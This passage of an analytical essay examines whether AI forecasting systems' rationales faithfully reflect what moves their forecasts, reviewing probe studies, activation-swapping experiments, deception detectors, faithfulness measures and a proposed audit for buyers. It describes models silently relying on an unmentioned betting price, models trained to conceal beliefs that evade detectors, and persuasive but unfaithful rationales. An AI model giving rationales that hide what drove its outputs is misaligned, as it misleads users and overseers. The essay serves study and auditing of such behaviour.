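Sarfati and colleagues next applied a probe to their ablation and injection experiments. For each of 1,792 cases, they compared how far the probe's output and the stated probability moved between the original and changed prompts. The sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.565, and their directions agreed in 83.6% of cases. In the 107 ablation cases where the forecast moved but the text apparently didn't, the directions agreed in 84 (78.5%), compared with about half expected from guessing.

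These figures come from a different probe than the calibration results, so the 0.044 calibration error does not apply here. This probe used attention pooling at layer 20, and the researchers had found attention probes to be persistently overconfident. Overconfidence matters little for detecting a change of direction.

The paper contrasts the 0.565 with the correlation of 0.215 between changes in the forecast and changes in the text. The 0.215 covers only the 1,303 ablation cases, while the 0.565 also includes 489 cases with an article written to mislead the model. Such articles probably produce larger shifts, which are easier to track. Reporting both correlations for the same 1,303 cases would show how much of the difference remains.

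Even then, we should expect a strong correlation with the stated probability, because both numbers estimate the chance that the model's answer is right and both depend on the same internal state. If removing an article makes a question harder, both should fall, whether or not the trace mentions the article. The same correlation could appear in a model whose rationales were always faithful.

The agreement in the 107 cases also doesn't establish that the missing article moved the forecast. An unknown number of these shifts may be chance differences between runs, which the ablation results don't rule out. If the probe's output depends on the trace, it may fall along with the stated probability when a run happens to develop a more doubtful argument. The probe is therefore only partly independent evidence. Reading it at the end of the prompt would be a better test, because the model hasn't yet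 generated any random text and only the change in the prompt can affect the result.

Removing an article can also change the probe's output even if the model never uses the article's content, because the probe pools activations over the prompt, including those of the article itself. If replacing an irrelevant article with another of the same length changed the output just as much, the change from removing an article would be poor evidence that the model had used it.

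The researchers also matched silent cases with openly reported ones in which the forecast had moved equally far. The probe's output moved less in the silent cases (0.065 against 0.088), and the researchers infer that the model processes the two kinds differently. Chance could produce the same pattern, because some variation arises when the model samples the final number, after the point where the probe stops reading. If more of the silent shifts come from this sampling, the probe will track them less closely.

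### Is the probe a lie detector?

The paper calls its probes "lie detectors", but the Eternis probe was trained on correct and incorrect forecasts, with no examples labelled honest or dishonest. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false. A wrong forecast is usually an honest mistake, and a trace that leaves out an article may contain no false statement. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) also distinguishes strategic deception from being wrong, and argues that labelling strategic deception requires claims about a model's beliefs and goals.

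A detector also needs an alarm threshold and a known false-alarm rate, and the paper gives neither. Suppose a detector flagged 80% of the 107 silent cases and 20% of the other 1,196 ablation cases. It would flag about 86 silent cases and 239 others, so only 26% of its flags would be correct. The method also needs a second run with the article removed, and the probe adds little at that point because the stated probabilities already show that the forecast has moved. Nobody has shown that the probe can identify an unfaithful rationale from a single run.

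When the probe's output does change, the change doesn't identify the reason. If removing the clearance article lowers the output, the model may have relied on the clearance, or the remaining articles may resemble those in questions where the model did badly. Probes built to detect lies have similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on examples where truth conflicted with some other property. In one test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer followed it. Every probe failed at least one of three such tests, and many were tracking whether the answer followed instructions or how likely the text was.

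Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to conceal something, such as a belief about the user's gender. Detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on models prompted to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on those trained to conceal, where 0.50 is chance. A language model that read the reasoning traces scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose traces revealed the hidden belief. Reading traces can't detect silent influence, which by definition leaves no sign in them.

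### From reading activations to changing them

One could train a more specific probe to recover a particular source, such as the betting price, from the merger forecaster's activations. It would probably succeed, because the model has just read the price. But as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out in a review of such methods, activations can hold information that the model never uses in its decision. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, on trials where a model had chosen the wrong candidate, a probe of its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, when chance was about 2%.

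To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change its activations and measure the effect on its output. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. They took the activations just after an answer the model was unsure of and copied them into the same position after an answer it was sure of. The model's stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence controlled for the disturbance that any swap causes, and swaps between answers with different confidence had effects beyond that.

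Activations associated with confidence can also affect whether a model answers a question. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), researchers added a pattern associated with high or low confidence to the same model's activations. At the greatest strength tested, the model declined to answer 66.5% of questions with the low-confidence pattern and 7.0% with the high-confidence pattern.

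A probe that predicts whether a model's answer is correct may not detect the activations that control its stated confidence. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for the activation directions that predicted correctness and stated confidence in three small open models. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two directions were almost perpendicular. Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's activations along its confidence direction raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 18% to 86%. A similar experiment on the Eternis model would push its activations along the probe's direction, w. If the stated probability didn't change, the probe would be detecting something that accompanies the forecast but doesn't control it.

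*Forecasting With LLMs* shows why this step matters in forecasting. Its researchers broke Gemma 3 27B's activations down into separate features and found five that seemed related to respecting a cutoff date or using later knowledge. Only one proved causally useful. Amplifying it made the model less likely to name acquisitions that became public only after the cutoff. Suppressing the features that seemed related to later knowledge had no effect, and no feature reliably changed the model's answers to the prediction-market questions the researchers had used to find the features.

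An experimenter could test the merger forecaster directly for silent influence. They would run the two prompts from the market-price test, which are identical except for a betting price of 27% in the first and 60% in the second, and copy the activations at the price from the second run into the first. If the forecast rises and the trace still contains no mention of the market, the price has influenced the forecast silently. Copying activations from another prompt that also gives 27% would control for the disturbance caused by the copying itself. A null result would be less informative, because information about the price may already have reached later tokens by the layer where the experimenter intervenes.

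### Access to the weights

All these methods require access to the model's internals, which commercial interfaces usually don't provide. A company can probe its own forecasting model, but its customers can't check the result. Each model also needs its own probe, and a probe for correctness requires many questions with known outcomes. When a system averages ten runs and then corrects the average, each probe reading describes only one of those runs.

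Xi and colleagues train a model to state the probe's number itself, so that using the model doesn't require access to its internal state. This cut Qwen3-14B's average calibration error on unfamiliar factual questions from 0.542 to 0.113. However, their method changes the confidence figures in the training traces but not the reasoning. In one trace, the model answers that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture (it was Glasgow), and gives 85% confidence because it has "heard this before". The researchers changed 85% to 66% and kept the explanation. They also discarded traces whose tone clashed with the new number, but an explanation can fit a number without being the reason the model gave it. A forecaster trained this way could therefore give better probabilities without its rationales explaining them any better.

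## What a rationale can be relied on for

People read rationales to decide how much to trust a forecast, find factual errors, inform another forecast, learn what news would change the forecast, correct the system, and persuade someone else. Only some of these uses need a faithful rationale. A reader can check a claim about a lawsuit against court records whether or not the lawsuit affected the forecast. But someone who plans to reconsider a deal if the shareholders drop the lawsuit needs to know that the lawsuit affected the forecast.

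### Deciding how far to trust the number

One view is that buyers should judge a forecaster by its record and ignore its rationales. The record tests the number the buyer will actually use, after any averaging and correction, and it doesn't depend on the vendor's candor. Hindustan Times reports that a bot built by one man, Jeffrey Liang, in under 150 hours and for a couple of thousand dollars, won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, beating four start-ups that had raised more than $15m between them. This result could be established without reading any of the bot's reasoning.

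Evidence from human forecasters supports much of this view. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 55,463 forecasts that people had submitted with written rationales to a geopolitical forecasting tournament between 2011 and 2015. They used GPT-4o to score each rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty reasoning patterns, such as using statistics, over-simplifying and expressing extreme confidence, and used a regression to combine these scores into one quality score per rationale. They measured a forecast's accuracy as its improvement in Brier score over the median of the 11 preceding forecasters, and a forecaster's accuracy as the average over a season of at least ten questions.

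The quality score correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters. The first correlation accounts for less than 4% of the variation in accuracy. No score could predict the accuracy of single forecasts very well, because chance plays a large part in any one outcome. Averaging over a season's forecasts removes much of that noise.

A forecaster's past accuracy predicted later accuracy better than the text did, with a correlation of 0.70 from one season to the next, compared with 0.55 for the text's quality score. For single forecasts, the text did slightly better than the forecaster's past accuracy (0.16 against 0.13). Text is therefore most useful when there is no record, as with a new system or a question that will take ten years to resolve. It can also help when a system has done well by copying betting markets, because its record is then a poor guide to its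 accuracy on questions that nobody is betting on.

The quality score was better for identifying weak forecasts than for finding the best ones. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by score. The lowest group's Brier score was 0.13 worse than the crowd's, and the third-lowest group's was 0.04 worse. Accuracy improved by only 0.01 from the fourth group to the sixth, and by 0.02 from the seventh to the ninth. A buyer could reasonably use such a score to decide which forecasts need a second look, but not to choose the best one.

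Readers without such a tool tend to rate longer rationales as more useful. Other forecasters rated 5,190 of the rationales for usefulness, and their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count. In the full data, that measure of length correlated with the accuracy of single forecasts at below 0.01. The ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.07, compared with 0.23 for the quality score. However, GPT-4o was given the probability beside each rationale and the human raters weren't, which gave it an advantage in detecting patterns such as whether the text fits the forecast. In a later study with different questions, people's ratings slightly outperformed the quality score on single forecasts (0.19 against 0.16), although they again correlated with length.

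A rationale's length should be even weaker evidence of accuracy when an AI wrote it. People who wrote longer rationales were somewhat more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.24), perhaps because writing takes effort and diligent people do more of it. A model can produce another page for a fraction of a cent, so length doesn't indicate the same effort. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) likewise warns against treating length as evidence of quality or calibration.

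### Do better AI rationales accompany better forecasts?

All these correlations come from rationales that people wrote. There seems to be no published study of comparable size that scores an AI forecaster's rationales one by one and compares the scores with outcomes. The closest studies compare whole models or check rationales against hindsight.

For Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues had a language model grade the reasoning of five models on their use of sources, extraction of evidence, synthesis, fit with the prediction and treatment of uncertainty. GPT-5 had the best average grade (3.88 out of 5) and the best Brier score (0.184), while Llama 4 Scout came last on both (2.68 and 0.219). Gemini 2.5 Flash came second for reasoning but fourth for accuracy. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.7, which could easily arise by chance with only five models. Stronger models also tend to do better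 on both measures, so even if the rankings matched perfectly, a buyer could not use them to decide which of one model's forecasts to trust.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) compared individual forecasts. Its agents answered questions about past events using only articles from before a simulated date, and in some conditions they also drew a graph of the events that would lead to the outcome. After each question resolved, another system built a reference graph of the events that had mattered. The researchers counted how many of the five most important events in the reference graph also appeared in the forecaster's graph, with a similar description and a date within a week. The graphs for correct forecasts included more of these events than the graphs for incorrect ones, and more of the sources cited in correct forecasts were relevant.

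Part of this link probably arises because the reference graph explains what happened, so a forecaster that expected the right outcome, even by luck, will tend to list the events leading to it. Drawing the graph didn't improve accuracy, and agents could write a better causal story and still choose a worse answer. Agents with search were right 68.8% of the time without a graph and 64.4% with one.

Buyers who use a model to grade rationales have reason to check its grades too. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), an AI judge and human evaluators scored 60 written forecasts about science with the same rubric, and their scores correlated at only 0.34. The average difference was small, 0.75 on a ten-point scale, so the judge might be adequate for comparing averages over many forecasts but not for ranking two particular rationales.

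### Finding errors and informing another forecaster

Some forecasters think a forecast's reasons are worth more than its probability. They argue that a probability leaves out most of what the forecaster learned: the sources, the base rates and the simple models of how such events unfold. Readers who have these can reuse them on other questions, replace a doubtful input, or find where two forecasters disagree. A forecaster who works with the start-up Preseen similarly argues in the newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that decision-makers struggle to act on the probability of one outcome, and need to know why it is likely and what would make it more or less so.

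Critics answer that rationales take time to write and that numbers alone are often enough. Few people want a written explanation with a weather forecast, and a change in a probability can alert people to news even if nobody explains it. Some people may also ask for reasons because they distrust the numbers, in which case they may distrust an AI-written explanation too. The objection about time and expense has weakened. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars.

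Readers who want the reasons for their own sake need them to be true more than faithful. If a rationale repeats an article's claim that a regulator has cleared a merger, learning that the claim is false is useful even if the model ignored it when forecasting. How much to adjust the forecast depends on whether the model used the claim, so the safest response is to correct the article in the prompt and run the forecast again.

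A second model can help find such errors, but it will miss many. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026) had a model judge whether an answer had adequate support, given a rationale for it. When the prompt asked only about support, harmless paraphrases of the rationale changed at most 2.5% of verdicts, while corrupted facts changed 10 to 22%. When the prompt also asked the model to check the rationale, swapping the names of people or things changed 34 to 55% of verdicts. Even then, the model found adequate support in 42 to 66% of cases with a corrupted rationale.

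Sound rationales can improve another model's forecasts. Yuan and colleagues trained a smaller model to reconcile inconsistent forecasts. It read clusters of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's probabilities and explanations, and revised the probabilities. On 1,587 ForecastBench questions, the revisions improved the Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. A version that did not see the explanations improved it by 2.7%, a significantly smaller gain. Averaging ten GPT-5.1 runs improved it by 6.6%.

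The explanations therefore contained information that the numbers didn't. Most of the gain in accuracy didn't depend on the logical relations between questions. The smaller model still improved by 8.9% when it read ten explanations of the same question instead.

This doesn't mean the explanations produced GPT-5.1's numbers. Its instructions put the probability first, then a brief explanation, then reasons for and against. If the model filled in the fields in that order, it wrote the explanation after the number. The explanation could still help the second model, which might give the lawsuit a more appropriate weight than GPT-5.1 had. Some of the benefit may come from the facts in the explanation rather than the reasoning. The comparisons didn't include a version that received only the retrieved articles, which would help separate the two.

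Combining forecasts requires rationales that faithfully disclose their sources. Suppose two forecasters start from 50% and each arrives at 70%. If they used independent evidence, the combined odds are (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. If they relied on the same article, the combined forecast should stay at 70%. When two systems copy the same betting price and neither mentions it, their rationales can look like independent evidence, and the combined forecast will be too confident.

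### Learning what would change the forecast

A reader who wants to know what to watch for needs more than true statements. If the rationale says that the lawsuit lowers the forecast, then the forecast should rise when the shareholders drop it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, built a measure of faithfulness on this idea. A predictor, which is another language model, sees a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question. It guesses how the first model will answer the new question, once with the first model's explanation and once without. The measure is

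(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of their errors (0.09/0.30), so the gain is 30%. A gain of zero means the explanation didn't help, and a negative gain means it made the predictors less accurate.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions about subjects such as heart disease, employees leaving their jobs and moral dilemmas. The two questions in a pair usually differed in one or two details, such as a patient's age. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So the explanations were more than sensible arguments that any good model could have made for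 the same answer.

About 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. The explanation was plausible, but a reader who relied on it would have wrongly predicted that the model would stay on course in the second case too.

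The tasks were mostly yes/no classifications of short profiles, so the percentages may not carry over to news forecasts, but the method does. Suppose a system gives the merger a 27% chance, and a rerun without the lawsuit gives 43%. People who see only the original forecast guess that the rerun gives 33%, and people who also read the rationale guess 37%. The average error falls by 41%, from 0.43 to 0.25 in log-odds. If the model had copied the betting price, the rerun would also have given 27%, and the rationale would have made the guesses worse.

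A trace may also hold clues that ordinary reading doesn't pick up. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, ran an open reasoning model ten times on each prompt and ten more times after removing each part of the prompt. They then trained a copy of the model to predict, from a single trace, how often the answer would recur and which parts of the prompt it depended on. The trained copy did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same traces as ordinary text. Its predictions got worse when the researchers withheld the reasoning. A vendor could train a similar monitor for a forecasting system, but would need the model's weights.

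### Correcting the system and persuading people

Correcting a forecast by editing its rationale is the most demanding use, because the rationale must influence the forecast, not just accurately reflect how it was made. Some systems for numerical series come close. *TimeOmni-o1* (2026) replaced the rationale's statement about the size of the coming values with five versions, from lowest to highest, and generated the forecast again. The forecast moved in the right direction 97% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. CHAIN computes part of its forecast from stated causes, so a user can change a cause's strength and recalculate. For an ordinary language model forecasting news events, correcting the evidence in the prompt is safer than editing the rationale, because the model may ignore or undo the edit.

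A rationale can persuade without being faithful, which makes persuasion the easiest use to abuse. In the tournament data, people rewarded length and factual detail. They hardly penalized extreme confidence, although it had the largest negative weight when Karvetski and colleagues used the patterns to predict accuracy. A vendor that tuned its rationales to please customers could make them longer and more detailed without improving its forecasts. An honest adviser can still use an untested rationale if they have checked its claims and present them as reasons to believe the merger may fail. To claim that the system gave 27% because of the lawsuit, the adviser would also need evidence about the system.

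A third view is that a rationale should be treated as testimony and tested, which requires that evidence. Courts check a witness's story against records and against what the witness did, rather than ignoring witnesses because some are mistaken or accepting a story because it is fluent. Explanations carry information about models' behaviour, as Mayne and colleagues found, but a substantial minority mislead, and readers can't identify these by how convincing they sound. Testing takes much more work than reading, but a buyer can test a sample to learn how the system usually behaves, even though this can't guarantee that any later rationale is faithful. This seems the right approach for anyone who wants to know what would change a forecast or why the system made it. Someone who only wants accurate forecasts can rely on the system's track record.

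### An audit for a buyer of forecasts

Suppose a company buys merger forecasts and wants to know what it can justifiably say about their rationales. It can do some of the checking with an ordinary subscription.

#### With a subscription only

The buyer chooses 100 questions that will resolve after the audit and asks each one three times in its original wording, three times in a paraphrase and three times in the negative. At the $8 that Alexander paid for his forecast about colds, these 900 forecasts cost $7,200. The repeats show how much the forecasts vary when the wording stays the same, which gives the buyer a baseline for comparing the wordings.

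Next, the buyer picks one rationale from each of 50 questions and checks its claims and citations. If it finds no serious errors, the true share of rationales with such errors could still be as high as 5.8%, because at that rate a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of containing none. Yuan and colleagues use this calculation in their spot checks. Five readers then guess the hidden number behind each of these 50 rationales and 50 others that a model wrote to fit arbitrary numbers.

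The 100 questions will eventually reveal gross errors in calibration, but comparing good systems takes far more questions. On the 1,587 questions that Yuan and colleagues used, an improvement of 0.014 in Brier score was clearly larger than chance would explain, but a difference of 0.004 between their method and averaging ten runs was not. For fine comparisons, the buyer should use the system's record on a public benchmark.

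#### With control of the prompt and trace

The vendor saves the articles for 100 questions and reuses them in every run. The buyer groups articles that report the same fact and removes three groups per question, one at a time. It runs each shortened prompt ten times. It also runs the original prompt twenty times, in two sets of ten, to measure how often chance alone produces an apparent effect. In another ten runs, it replaces an irrelevant article with one of similar length. That makes 60 runs per question, or 6,000 in all.

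In the Eternis experiment, Sarfati and colleagues found that about a third of removals shifted the forecast by more than 0.05. At that rate, 300 removals would give about 100 cases to examine. If the traces did not mention the removed fact in 23 of those cases, the 95% interval for the omission rate would be about 16 to 32%, or somewhat wider because some cases share a question. Two people should judge a sample of the traces for mentions, and a model can judge the rest if its judgments match theirs on that sample.

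The buyer can use the same runs, with no extra computing, to test whether a rationale helps readers predict the system's forecasts. Readers see the original forecast, with or without its rationale, and guess the forecast after each removal. On 50 of the questions, the buyer also varies a betting price in the prompt, with ten runs at each of two prices (1,000 runs).

For the same 50 questions, the buyer changes an important quantity in the trace, such as the base rate, lets the model continue, and compares the results with continuations from an unedited trace. The buyer also makes the model answer with none, half and all of the reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that disrupting a trace's format by itself changes a model's behaviour, so raw counts of changed answers exaggerate how much the model depends on its reasoning. The buyer should therefore also replace the reasoning with neutral filler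 as a control. At ten runs per condition, the six conditions require another 3,000 runs. These runs don't search for news, so each should cost much less than a full forecast.

A vendor with access to the weights could also run the activation-copying test for silent influence, but buyers can learn most of what they need by changing the prompt.

#### What the buyer may say

| Result | The buyer may say | The buyer may not say |
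|---|---|---|
| The numbers match outcomes on many resolved questions | The forecasts are reliable on questions of this kind | The stated reasons produced them |
| A check of 50 rationales finds no serious error | Probably fewer than 6% contain one | The rationales omit nothing |
| Readers guess the hidden number, and do so less well for invented rationales | The text fits the number | The text explains how the system reached it |
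| Traces nearly always mention facts whose removal moves the forecast | The rationales usually report the evidence that matters | This particular rationale is complete |
| A new betting price moves the forecast and the traces don't mention it | The system relies on the market without disclosing it | The other reasons had no influence |
| Readers predict changes better with the rationale | It helps to show what news would move the forecast | Its predictions will be right each time |
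| Editing the base rate moves the forecast by the calculated amount | Users can correct the forecast through the text | The system needs the text to forecast |

Before calling a rationale unfaithful because an edit had no effect, the buyer should check whether the trace rejected the edit.

The vendor can print the most useful results beside each important forecast. For the merger, an invented note might read:

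> The forecast is 27%, which is the average of ten runs, 36%, after our standard correction. The rationale comes from one run, which gave 33%. Repeated forecasts typically vary by about 2 points. The forecast falls to 18% without the reports of the regulator's clearance and rises to 35% without the lawsuit. Changing the betting price in the prompt from 27% to 60% raises the forecast to 42%. Three of the ten traces mention the price.

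A customer who reads this note learns that the clearance and the lawsuit both affect the forecast, and that it also depends heavily on a betting market that most of the traces leave out. If the market moves, the customer should expect the forecast to follow, whatever happens in court. The figures apply only to the version of the system that produced them, so the vendor has to repeat the tests after changing the model, the prompt or the search service.
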